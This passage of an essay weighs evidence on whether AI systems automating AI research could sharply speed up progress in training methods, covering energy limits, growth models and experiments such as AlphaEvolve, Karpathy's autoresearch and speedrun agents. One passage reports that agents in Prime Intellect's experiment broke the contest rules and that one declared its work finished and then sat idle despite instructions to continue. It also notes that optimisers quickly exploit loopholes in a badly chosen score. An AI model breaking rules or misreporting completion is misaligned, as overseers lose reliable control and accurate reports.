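| More chips, with energy captured on Earth | about 5 | 100 times AI's share of electricity, 3,000 times the energy supply |
| More chips, with all the Sun's energy | about 14 | A further billionfold increase in energy |

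Landauer's limit is the least energy that erasing a bit of information can take, and it allows at most about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and returns 8, so it erases about 8, and intermediate steps bring the total to roughly 10. That allows at most about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, compared with about 10¹³ today. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might get past the limit.

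None of this limits the number of operations that a training method needs. People often cite the brain's low power, about 12 watts, as a sign of how inefficient AI is, but much of the difference comes from the number of operations rather than the chips. At that power, a brain uses about 1.1 × 10¹⁰ joules over 30 years. Davidson and Houlden's research AI would use 10¹⁵ joules on present chips, about 90,000 times as much. On their figures, a factor of 10,000 comes from the AI needing more operations, which a better method would reduce, and a factor of only 9 comes from each operation taking more energy, which a better chip would reduce.

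### Dettmers's case that little is left

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, is best known for methods that run and fine-tune large models with low-precision numbers. Dettmers's *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) argues that people who expect large further gains forget that computation is physical. A processor has to gather data from different places and then combine it. Smaller transistors reduce the resources needed for arithmetic, but the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance. Small and large caches on a chip use the same technology, but the large ones are slower simply because they are further from the processing core. Dettmers thinks that it would be easy to build a chip that does 10¹⁹ operations a second, but that no memory could supply it with data fast enough.

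He then applies this reasoning to architectures. A Transformer's attention combines distant information, and the small networks between the attention steps process it locally. He considers the design "close to physically optimal" because these are about the simplest ways to do both jobs, and he thinks that even a superintelligence could not meaningfully improve it. He adds that related ideas overlap. For example, state-space models, an alternative to attention, look very different from Transformers but address the same problem, so neither can gain much over the other. In his view, each further step of progress in a mature field takes exponentially more resources.

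He claims that hardware performance per dollar peaked around 2018. Later processors improved through one-time changes, such as faster memory and the use of 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers. He expected gains from better connections between processors to run out in 2026 or 2027.

Epoch AI found that performance per dollar rose by 49 per cent a year over the same period, with a 90 per cent interval of 36 to 66 per cent. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after adjusting for inflation, but is about 200 times as fast, so it delivers about 37 times the performance per dollar. This contradicts the claim of a peak in 2018, but Dettmers could reply that the features behind the rise are now used up.

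Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level processor code at Together AI, wrote a reply to Dettmers and debated him on the podcast *The End of GPU Scaling?* Fu points out that leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often use only about 20 per cent of their processors' capacity (Together AI, *Research POV*, 2025). That is about half the 39 per cent that one of Byrnes's commenters listed for Llama 4, probably because processors are twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the percentage depends on which speed counts as full capacity. Fu also notes that the models of 2025 were trained on older hardware, so they did not yet reflect the effect of the newest chips. Together AI sells computing services and benefits if customers believe him.

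Even if Fu is right, the gain he describes is limited to about tenfold. Going from 20 per cent to full capacity would be a fivefold gain, and 4-bit arithmetic might double that, but all of it comes from doing the same operations faster. Fu helped to develop FlashAttention, a 2022 method that computes the same attention as standard methods but moves much less data to and from slow memory. It appeared five years after the Transformer, so a design can look settled while its use of memory is still far from optimal.

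The main gap in Dettmers's argument is that it addresses how efficiently a chip can process a token, but not how much a model learns from it. Physics can limit the efficiency of running a Transformer, but it doesn't explain why a model should need 15 trillion tokens. Better filtering, reasoning training and the Chinchilla correction all improved models greatly while leaving data movement inside the chip almost unchanged. Dettmers also asserts that the Transformer is close to optimal without calculating how close. Mixture-of-experts layers need several times fewer operations for the same result, although they need more memory and communication, as he would predict.

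His account of the brain even supports part of Davidson and Houlden's case. He argues that human intelligence stopped growing because a pregnant woman could not absorb enough energy to feed a fetus with a larger brain. A data centre does not have this constraint, so the brain's efficiency need not be the limit for machines.

Seven weeks after the essay, Dettmers described his own team's work on AI systems that fix bugs in software. With only 32 processors and 500 training examples, the team made models with 8 billion parameters almost as good as the leading ones at searching through code. In a later method, they told a teacher model that correct code contained a bug, and trained other models on the improvements it made. After a few processor-days of this training, a 32-billion-parameter model matched or beat its teacher on a particular company's code. These gains are narrow, and they depend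 on a teacher that someone else had trained at much greater expense. Dettmers would probably say they fill gaps in capability, which he accepts that AI can do. But his team found them with fewer than 100 processors, in a kind of training that few people had worked on for long.

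## Whether better methods are getting harder to find

Progress in training methods can slow long before it reaches any limit, because each gain may take more research than the last. The NanoGPT speedrun illustrates this on a small scale. Its first 21 changes made training about 15 times as fast, an average gain of 14 per cent per change. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports on a 2026 study of the contest by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. By the time of the study, 82 changes had made training 33 times as fast, so the later 61 averaged only 1.3 per cent each. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and also had an AI model estimate the effort behind each change. Both methods produced an estimate of about 16 hours of work per 1 per cent of speed-up, and the contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

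Better methods can get harder to find without slowing progress if research effort rises faster than the difficulty. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes this point and cites Bloom and colleagues, economists who found that research productivity fell in many industries while research effort grew. AI could increase research effort much faster than hiring does, because a more efficient method lets the same hardware run more AI systems doing research. Whether progress slows then depends on whether the extra AI researchers make up for the extra difficulty.

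### Returns to research

The returns to research, written r, are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 1 and a field has used 100 researcher-years so far, its next three doublings of efficiency will take another 100, then 200, then 400 researcher-years. A constant staff of 100 people would need one year, then two, then four.

Now suppose that 100 AI researchers take over on fixed hardware, and that their number doubles whenever efficiency does. The table shows the next three doublings of efficiency, done by 100, 200 and 400 AI researchers respectively.

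| r | Researcher-years needed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 300, 1,200, 4,800 | 3, 6 and 12 years |
| 1 | 100, 200, 400 | 1 year each |
| 2 | 41, 59, 83 | 5, 3.5 and 2.5 months |

Improvements get harder to find in every row. If r is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty and progress speeds up. If r is below 1, progress slows but doesn't stop. Even when r is 0.5, efficiency rises eightfold in 21 years.

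The speedrun gives a crude example. If every change took the same amount of work, cumulative effort almost quadrupled between the 21st change and the 82nd while speed rose 2.2-fold, which implies an r of about 0.6. Counting work on the program before the contest began would raise r.

### How Davidson and Houlden reach 1.2

Epoch AI estimates that training efficiency in computer vision doubled about 1.4 times whenever the number of researchers doubled. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), the survey behind this estimate, gives a 90 per cent interval of 0.82 to 2.42 for this ratio, called r. The intervals are wider for data efficiency in reinforcement learning (0.46 to 3.67) and for linear programming, a standard method of optimisation (0.25 to 3.10). Computer chess has the best data, and its r is about 0.83.

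In their Forethought paper, Davidson and Houlden start from 1.4 and adjust it to describe AI researchers working on fixed hardware.

| Step | r afterwards | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | Data on researchers and efficiency |
| AI researchers also become more capable | 2.8 | Small experiments and studies of human productivity |
| Post-training improves too | 4 | Judgment |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 | Judgment |
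| Researchers get no larger machines to design for | 1.7 | Two measures of progress in vision |
| Returns worsen before AI takes over | 1.2 | Assumed steady decline |

The first adjustment is needed because a developer can use a more efficient method to train a smarter model as well as run more copies of the old one. Davidson and Houlden judge that training a model with twice the effective compute is about as useful as having four times as many copies.

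Davidson and Houlden adjust r for machine size by comparing two measures of progress in image recognition. Efficiency doubled every 9 months by Epoch AI's measure, but every 16 months by OpenAI's, which held performance fixed at AlexNet's level. They therefore multiply r by 9/16. Data from Gundlach and colleagues support a reduction of about this size for language models, and a much larger one if the comparison starts after the Transformer was introduced.

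Only the starting figure comes from data on research effort, and the final figure is sensitive to the guesses made after it. Without the allowance for post-training, the median would be about 0.8. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which implies about a 60 per cent chance that r is above 1.

### The growth equation and its results

Their model of progress after AI takes over the research is

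g = a·R^λ/S^β

Here S is the quality of the AI software, g is its growth rate, R is research effort, and a is a constant that sets the starting speed. The exponent β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. The exponent λ is below 1 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work.

Research effort, R, combines AI labour with compute for experiments. In the median case the two have equal weight, so doubling the labour alone raises R by 41 per cent. With λ at 0.6, progress then becomes 23 per cent faster. But better software also makes the next improvement harder to find, and with β at 0.25 this cancels most of the gain. Each doubling of software therefore takes only about 3 per cent less time than the one before. In the model, r also falls steadily to zero as software approaches its effective limit. In the median case r drops below 1 a sixth of the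 way to that limit, and progress starts to slow.

Davidson and Houlden start the simulation by assuming that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher and that each thinks 30 times as fast. They guess that software progress would then jump to 2 to 32 times its 2020–2024 speed, with a median of 8. Five researchers in a survey expected this workforce to speed up overall AI progress by 2 to 20 times.

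The simulation gives about a 60 per cent chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of fitting in more than ten. These are years of overall progress at recent rates, and Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that progress to software. Three years of progress from software alone therefore equals six years of ordinary software progress. A constant eightfold speed-up would be enough for that, even if r were exactly 1, so the 60 per cent figure depends heavily on the initial jump. Ten years would take an average speed-up of 20 times, which requires a much larger jump or strong acceleration afterwards. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its specific numbers.

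### Weak data and growing budgets

Estimates of r need a measure of research effort, and the usual measures are poor. Counting papers or staff in one field misses ideas from elsewhere, such as residual connections, which came to language models from image recognition. If outside research grew more slowly than research within the field, including it would raise the estimate of r. But estimates can also be too high. Analysts often divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort, and *Estimating Idea Production* found that this probably overstates the returns in computer chess by a lot.

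Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, compares growth rates of this kind and concludes that efficiency has probably grown faster than research effort. It also cites a study of algorithms in general, which found that for problems with very large inputs, nearly half of algorithm families had hardly improved over several decades, while about a quarter had doubled in efficiency more than once a year. Returns can evidently differ widely between kinds of software, so a figure for computer vision is weak evidence about language models.

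A second problem is that much of the past gain seems to have depended on growing computing budgets, so AI researchers on fixed hardware may find less than the record suggests. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which a better algorithm helps only until it has made full use of the available compute. After that, AI stops improving until someone adds hardware.

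They also offer the reply that researchers may have found methods suited to large budgets because their budgets were growing, which gave them little reason to look for anything else. AI systems working on fixed hardware would look for methods that suit it. The NanoGPT Slowrun, a contest that rewarded using less text, gives this reply some support, since contestants cut the amount of training text needed tenfold within weeks. But they did so by using more compute, and research on fixed hardware would have to save compute.

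### Researchers and experiments

Even excellent researchers have to test their ideas, and tests take compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well researchers can substitute for experiments, using the elasticity of substitution. If compute becomes 10 per cent cheaper relative to wages and laboratories then use 20 per cent more compute per researcher, the elasticity is about 2. If the elasticity is above 1, additional researchers can largely make up for a lack of compute. If it is below 1, a fixed supply of compute caps research effort, however many researchers there are. Progress could then accelerate indefinitely only if new ideas made later ones easier to find. In that case, human researchers could have set off the same acceleration without AI.

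Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how easily compute and researchers can replace each other. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee, which gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. They then assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the leading models. Those models grew so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages. On this assumption the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that researchers cannot replace experiments at all.

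The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance. The one-third figure comes from a news report about OpenAI in 2024, but Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute on experiments as on final training runs that year. If the ratio changed over time, both elasticities could be wrong.

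The same uncertainty affects Davidson and Houlden's reduction of r from 4 to 3 to account for experiment compute. If that compute had grown as fast as the number of researchers, half of the past gains would be due to it under their equation, and r would fall to 2, which would lower the final median to about 0.8. If only experiments close to the size of the leading models matter, and their number hasn't grown, r would stay at 4.

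Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so fixed hardware can run more experiments if they stay the same size. Whitfill and Wu note that the number of near-frontier experiments doesn't rise if developers use the same efficiency gains to train a more powerful leading model. Researchers can also learn more from small experiments. In interviews for AI 2027, a forecast of rapid AI progress, researchers expected to work only 40 per cent more slowly with a tenth of the compute. That suggests compute isn't a tight constraint for today's teams, but a laboratory with millions of AIs doing research would have far less compute for each one.

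Training each new generation of AI also takes months, which could delay the feedback. A developer could use some of the efficiency gains to shorten training instead of making the model more capable. When Davidson and Houlden added this to their simulation, the results barely changed.

### Limits on dividing the work

In the growth equation, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same percentage however many there already are. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this can't be right. No number of engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to identify, build and test improvements, usually over several rounds. AI research has similar delays, because part of every training run has to wait for earlier calculations to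 finish, and researchers need the results of one experiment to choose the next.

A laboratory also cannot avoid the wait by trying every possibility at once. Even if each parameter could take only two values, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, far too many to store, let alone try.

Trammell's model therefore limits research effort to what tools can divide and coordinate. These tools include simulators that allow many tests at once and software that organises teams of AI agents. If the tools improve at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual result holds. If they improve more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates without limit, but later. If they improve more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep it rising.

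AI systems that do research may be much easier to coordinate than human researchers. New copies can start with everything the others know, without years of training, and they can share code and experiment logs. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them may explore fewer ideas than a thousand people would. Trammell thinks developers could eventually make the copies more varied. He expects automated research to produce a technological explosion anyway, though perhaps a delayed one. Hardly anyone has measured how fast coordination improves. To measure it, he suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a task such as the NanoGPT speedrun and recording how much they achieve in a fixed time.

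### Whether the feedback can sustain itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback is now, while humans still do much of the research. On fixed hardware, AI progress accelerates by itself if the product of three quantities is above 1:

(returns to research) × (research effort gained from more capable AI) × (capability gained from better algorithms)

They put the first quantity at about 1, because algorithms improved roughly threefold a year and research effort grew at about the same rate. The third comes from Epoch AI's index of models' abilities. A model gains about 6.5 points when its effective compute rises 2.7-fold, so each additional point has to increase research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

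The actual figure comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. If all of that gain came from the 16 points, each point added about 9 per cent to productivity. Meeting the condition would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

The fourfold figure is probably too high, because it comes from engineers' own impressions and engineering is only part of research. But if algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Ho has guessed, the returns to research double and the requirement falls to about 7 per cent per point, which the engineers' figure would meet. The 9 per cent is also an average over a period in which AI became more useful to researchers, so the latest models may add more. In a note for METR (2026), two of the researchers who wrote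 the paper call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

AI progress could also speed up for a while and then stall. Suppose two parts of training each take half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that part's compute to almost nothing would nearly double overall efficiency, and then the gains would stop. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that can pick only the low-hanging fruit. More agents would find the easy improvements sooner, but only more capable agents could find the harder ones.

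Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, includes this difference between more researchers and better ones in a growth model. No number of AI copies can do a task that the AI isn't capable of, just as no number of first-year students could do the work of an outstanding researcher. With Tadepalli's central assumptions, if AI can do half of all research tasks, even unlimited AI labour would raise research output only about sixfold. At 90 per cent of tasks, the limit is about 370-fold. More capable AI isn't enough by itself either, because fixed hardware can run only a limited number of copies, and those copies would have more tasks to cover. A self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires returns above 1 for both capability and efficiency.

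Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both conditions held in 49 per cent of his simulations. The lower estimate from Cunningham and colleagues is compatible with this, because they ask how strong the feedback is now, while Tadepalli asks where recent trends would eventually lead. His model leaves out limits on compute for training and experiments, so the true chance is lower if those limits matter.

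The largest source of uncertainty in the simulations is how fast efficiency improves each year. Knowing that rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates by itself, compared with 24 per cent for all the other inputs together. This acceleration never happened in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it happened in 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

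## What AI systems have found when they do the research

Growth models take the returns to research as an input, so they can't show what an AI researcher would find. Since 2025, several groups have gathered more direct evidence by letting AI systems search for better training code, settings or methods. These searches have mostly produced faster code and better settings for known methods, and people have chosen nearly all of the goals.

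### AlphaEvolve and the Gemini kernel

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves programs by repeatedly varying and selecting them. A person supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs and scores candidate programs. A language model takes some of the best programs so far and rewrites parts of them. The evaluator scores the new versions, which are added to the collection of programs used in the next round. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection, with the evaluator as the measure of fitness.

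Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that its AI system sped up part of the code that trains Google's Gemini models. That part was a kernel, a small program that carries out a single operation on the processor. The system found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into smaller ones, which made the kernel 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. These figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5 per cent of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. The new code does the same calculation faster, so it had no effect on how much the model learned from its text. Google DeepMind adds that such work used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments.

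AlphaEvolve came closer to a new training method while working on a mathematical problem. Multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices takes 64 multiplications by the ordinary method and 49 by applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice. AlphaEvolve found a way to do it in 48 for matrices of complex numbers by redesigning a program that uses gradient descent to search for such algorithms. It changed the program's optimizer, starting weights and loss function, which are also parts of a neural network's training method. But the search had an exact answer that a computer could check, and nobody has shown that the redesigned procedure helps to train language models.

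Google also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about 75 per cent of cases and beat it in 20 per cent. The matches could mean that the known solutions were the best possible, or that the search got stuck at the same point people had.

Choosing the score to optimise can be a large part of the work, and a program given the wrong score quickly finds loopholes. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes how experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months refining their goals, because they discovered some of the constraints on a valid solution only after seeing early results.

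Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), published a year after the first announcement, reports a much larger gain. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest Transformers and also improved the model's quality. The 2026 announcement doesn't explain what changed or how well Klarna had tuned the model before. The gain for Gemini may have been only 1 per cent because Google's engineers had already removed most of the waste from their own code.

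### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy set an AI coding agent to improve the training of nanochat, his small language model. He called the system autoresearch. According to Garry's List, it has three files. The first prepares the data and never changes. The second holds the model, the optimizer and the training loop in about 630 lines of code, all of which the agent may edit. The third contains Karpathy's instructions. The agent changes the code, trains a model for a fixed time, and keeps the change if the model predicts unseen text better.

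*'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that an AI agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. The agent worked on a 12-layer model, but the changes also helped a 24-layer one. Together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or about 11 per cent, an average of 0.6 per cent per change. A search that tries 700 changes and keeps the best will keep some that helped only by luck, so the result on the larger model is better evidence than the scores from the search itself.

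Most of the improvements were better settings or corrections of oversights. gu-log's *AI agent started tuning hyperparameters on its own* lists three: Karpathy's attention layers lacked a scaling factor, he had applied no regularisation to one group of embeddings, and he had set the attention window too conservatively. A separate run of 83 experiments kept 15 changes, including a halved batch size, a short warmup and a longer final decline in the learning rate. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that Karpathy considered the gains real but did not call them novel or groundbreaking research.

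Some critics told Karpathy he had rediscovered AutoML, a set of older techniques that search automatically for good architectures and settings. He replied that those techniques were far weaker, because a language model can write arbitrary code, read about other people's work and learn from its earlier experiments. He has also conceded that, without more specific instructions, the agent falls back on something like ordinary tuning. The agent could have changed almost anything in the program, but most of the changes it found useful were the kind AutoML looks for.

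The size of the gain also depends on who tuned the model before. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, reported a 19 per cent improvement after 37 experiments on a company model. Karpathy had tuned nanochat by hand for months, and an agent still found an 11 per cent improvement. That suggests that skilled people miss some improvements in small models because they don't have time to try every setting. These improvements are modest, however. Just before the agent's changes, two people had cut nanochat's training time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours by switching to a different data set, a far larger gain than the agent's 20 changes together.

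RepoPilot, a site that automatically summarises code, lists a second round of autoresearch on nanochat that cut the time by a further 8 per cent, to 1.65 hours, by 14 March. The site does not explain the second round, so the improvement could have come from almost any part of the program.

### Speedrun records from known ideas

The NanoGPT speedrun allows a more direct comparison, because people and AI systems have worked on the same program. In April 2026 METR (2026) sorted the contest's 77 records by how original they were and where their ideas came from. Four were credited to a person and an AI system together. Two of these used faster kernels. A third improved how the processors shared the work and adjusted the network's skip connections, and the fourth raised the minimum learning rate and trained on shorter texts first.

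METR rated all four as shallow to moderate and found that each imported or adapted existing ideas. But recent human records looked much the same, and four cases are too few to show a difference. It's also unclear how closely people directed the systems, how much compute they used and how many attempts failed. One of the systems, Station, found a bug that human contestants had missed for months. The compiled code had been ignoring a setting for the size of the attention window.

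In a larger experiment, the company Prime Intellect set two AI agents to work on the contest track that is scored by training steps and allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings. The agents were Codex, running OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that the agents made about 10,000 runs in two weeks, using 14,000 processor-hours. Claude Code reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, 2 per cent fewer than the 2,990 of the best human entry at the time.

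The winning program used retuned settings and combined several variants of Muon and SOAP that human contestants had published. The agents needed those publications to keep improving. Claude Code found one important variant, Contra-Muon, only because the researchers had to restart it, which led it to recheck the contest's latest entries. Neither agent reliably checked for new human work once a run had started.

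Prime Intellect also ran a series of experiments in which every idea had to pass a check for novelty before the agents could try it. The agents wrote down many ideas, but none improved the baseline. This is the clearest negative result on invention among these cases, though the agents' experimental technique may explain part of it. When they tested a new optimizer, they sometimes adjusted its special settings without first retuning the learning rate, and then abandoned it. Prime Intellect isn't convinced that the agents were right to abandon all of these ideas. Human researchers have made a similar mistake that favored their own optimizers, by failing to tune AdamW when they compared it with them.

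Codex also stopped some runs before the learning rate had finished falling, when a good method can still look bad. Both agents kept adding components and rarely tried removing any. After Prime Intellect had Claude Code remove unnecessary parts and retune the rest, the record improved by about 20 steps, a third of its final lead over the human entry.

The experiment was less autonomous than the number of runs suggests. People intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on the work, but also when an agent broke the rules or spent too long on one method. Early on, they reminded the agents to keep improving on each new record instead of stopping once they had beaten 3,500 steps. In its first session, Claude Code was idle for about 22 hours after declaring its work finished, despite instructions to continue. Prime Intellect calls the experiment informal and considers the result a lower bound.

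In June 2026, the start-up Recursive claimed the best results so far on nanochat, the speedrun and tests of kernel code, all from a single automated system (CLS, 2026, *Excited to share these preliminary results on our internal autoresearch system*). Recursive built the system itself and describes the results as preliminary.

### A training program 52 times as fast

Anthropic gives each new model the same test, which is to speed up code that trains a small language model using only an ordinary processor (CPU) as much as possible. Anthropic sets the goal and the checks that the code still gives correct results. *Automating AI Research*, by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, lists the average speed-ups.

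| Model | Date | Average speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 30 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 52 |

A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a factor of 4. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the latest result superhuman for this kind of work. It doesn't give a figure for what a person could reach in several weeks.

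A program can train a model faster without using a better learning method. If a program takes 52 hours to train a model on a million sentences, and a rewritten version does the same arithmetic in one hour, the resulting model is no better, and the loss still falls by the same amount for each sentence. Measured in operations, the compute-equivalent gain is 1, which means no gain. A better learning method would reach the same loss with fewer operations, for example because it needed only half of the sentences.

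Savings from faster code also run out sooner. If the rewritten program does the same arithmetic at the same precision, the original can't have used more than about 2 per cent of the processor's capacity, because 52 times 2 per cent is more than 100 per cent. Large training runs already use far more of their capacity, so faster code can speed them up much less. The rise from 2.9 to 52 is evidence that AI systems have become much better at this kind of engineering, but it doesn't show how much the cost of training a leading model could fall.

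The skill may still speed up the search for better methods. Most ideas fail, and a team whose small experiments run twice as fast can test twice as many ideas on the same machines. But a kernel is unusually easy for an AI system to work on, as Clark notes, because a program can check its speed and its result within minutes. It takes far longer to find out whether a new training method produces a better model at large scale.

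### Open-ended research

Anthropic's best example of an AI system that did more than tune code comes from AI safety. The question was whether a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one, so any good answer is a training method. Researchers score each method by how much it closes the gap between the weak model's score and the score the strong model gets when it learns from correct answers. If those scores are 60 and 80 per cent, a method that gets the strong model to 70 per cent has closed half of the gap. Two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. A group of agents built on Claude closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute.

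The agents proposed their own hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with each other, while people chose the problem and how to score the results. The agents had about ten times as many working hours as the two researchers, assuming the researchers worked normal weeks. More importantly, the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, so the 97 per cent overstates what the agents found. The same problem is common with human inventions, so it doesn't show that AI systems are worse at research.

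Agents did worse in a test closer to ordinary product development. In PostTrainBench, an agent is given a small open model and has to improve the model's score on one benchmark by further training. Clark reports that the best agents scored 25 to 28 per cent in April 2026, on average over several models and benchmarks. The versions trained by the models' own developers scored 51 per cent, which is a demanding standard because those developers are experienced teams at leading laboratories.

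Anthropic has tried to measure research judgment separately. It collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had made a wrong choice, showed a model only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51 per cent of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview, five months later, won 64 per cent.

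The comparison included only cases in which the researcher had gone wrong, so a model that suggested almost any other sensible step would have had a good chance of being judged better. These percentages therefore do not show that the model has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. The improvement between models is more informative, although the model judging them belongs to the same family. Anthropic says that large gaps remain when Claude has to choose goals.

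### Whether improvement needs new ideas

Clark doubts that AI systems can yet invent radical new ideas, but he thinks they may not need to. In his view the field mostly advances when people enlarge a working system, see what breaks and fix it. *When AI builds itself* makes the same argument and treats inventions such as the Transformer as exceptions that come years apart.

The speedrun gives this view some support. By METR's count, ideas imported from papers or software libraries multiplied training speed by 6.7, ideas adapted from existing work by another 3.0, and ideas invented for the contest by 1.6. An AI system that could only import and adapt ideas might therefore have made training about 20 times as fast, compared with 31 times for all the ideas together. But somebody had to invent the imported ideas first. The contest also began with an old program, so contestants could draw on years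 of published research that a frontier laboratory has already used.

Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction suggests the opposite for architecture and training rules, since two changes account for 88 per cent of the gain at 2023 budgets. One, the Transformer, was a new design, and nothing in these cases resembles it. The other, the Chinchilla correction, came from careful experiments that tested a rule everyone was using. An AI agent told to check that rule could probably have run those experiments. Station's discovery of the ignored setting shows that agents sometimes notice what people have overlooked, but deciding that a widely trusted rule was worth checking would have been harder.

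AI systems may be better at improving data than at improving architecture. Improving a data set involves reading, sorting and rewriting huge amounts of text, and language models already do much of this work. The gains also build up from many small steps. But none of the published searches described here concentrated on data, and Karpathy's set-up ruled it out by not letting the AI change the file that prepared the text. We can therefore learn little from these searches about data, the part of the training method that seems to have improved small models most since 2019.

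Claims that a model helped to build its successor rarely establish whether it found a better training method. OpenAI said in February 2026 that GPT-5.3-Codex had been "instrumental in creating itself". Its staff described using the model to monitor training runs, analyse data from them and clean up a data set. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, said in March that its M2.7 model had helped with reinforcement learning experiments and improved its own learning process. Neither company credited its model with a specific training method that others could test.

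### The laboratories' own figures

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based that judgment on its own measurements. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to the company, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labour by mid-August.

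With the median values in Davidson and Houlden's growth equation, 4.1 times as much labour would speed up progress by only about 50 per cent, even if an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's. The speed-up is smaller than the increase in labour because research also needs experiments, and some of the extra work duplicates other work. If the agents mainly do easier tasks, the effect would be smaller still.

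Anthropic also measures how much AI increases its own staff's output. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase, and in the second quarter the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code and not their quality. In March the company polled 130 employees from its research teams, and their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller.

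Outsiders can check only a little of this. Epoch AI studied the public code of OpenAI's Codex and found that the share of working days on which contributors completed a very demanding piece of work rose from about 2 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8 per cent a year later. Codex is a coding product, so the rise is evidence of faster engineering. Nobody has yet published a comparable measure for the discovery of better training methods, and the laboratories hold the records needed to produce one.

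## Whether progress could stop when a smarter system takes over research

The AI systems that do research today mostly find faster code and better settings. Forecasts of a rapid acceleration assume a far more able system, and some people argue that progress in training methods is very unlikely to stop just as such a system takes over. The argument has three premises:

1. Researchers have kept finding better training methods.
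2. Mathematics and hardware determine the best possible method, so the limit is the same whoever is looking.
3. A smarter researcher would find at least the methods that humans would have found.

Suppose that progress stopped at handover, the point at which AI systems take over the research. The third premise implies that humans would have found nothing more after that date either, and the second rules out the change of researcher as the reason. It would then be a remarkable coincidence that better methods ran out on that date, after decades in which they hadn't.

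The argument is only about when progress would stop. It includes no estimate of how much remains to be found, and it is consistent with progress stopping a year after the handover.

### Where the argument comes from

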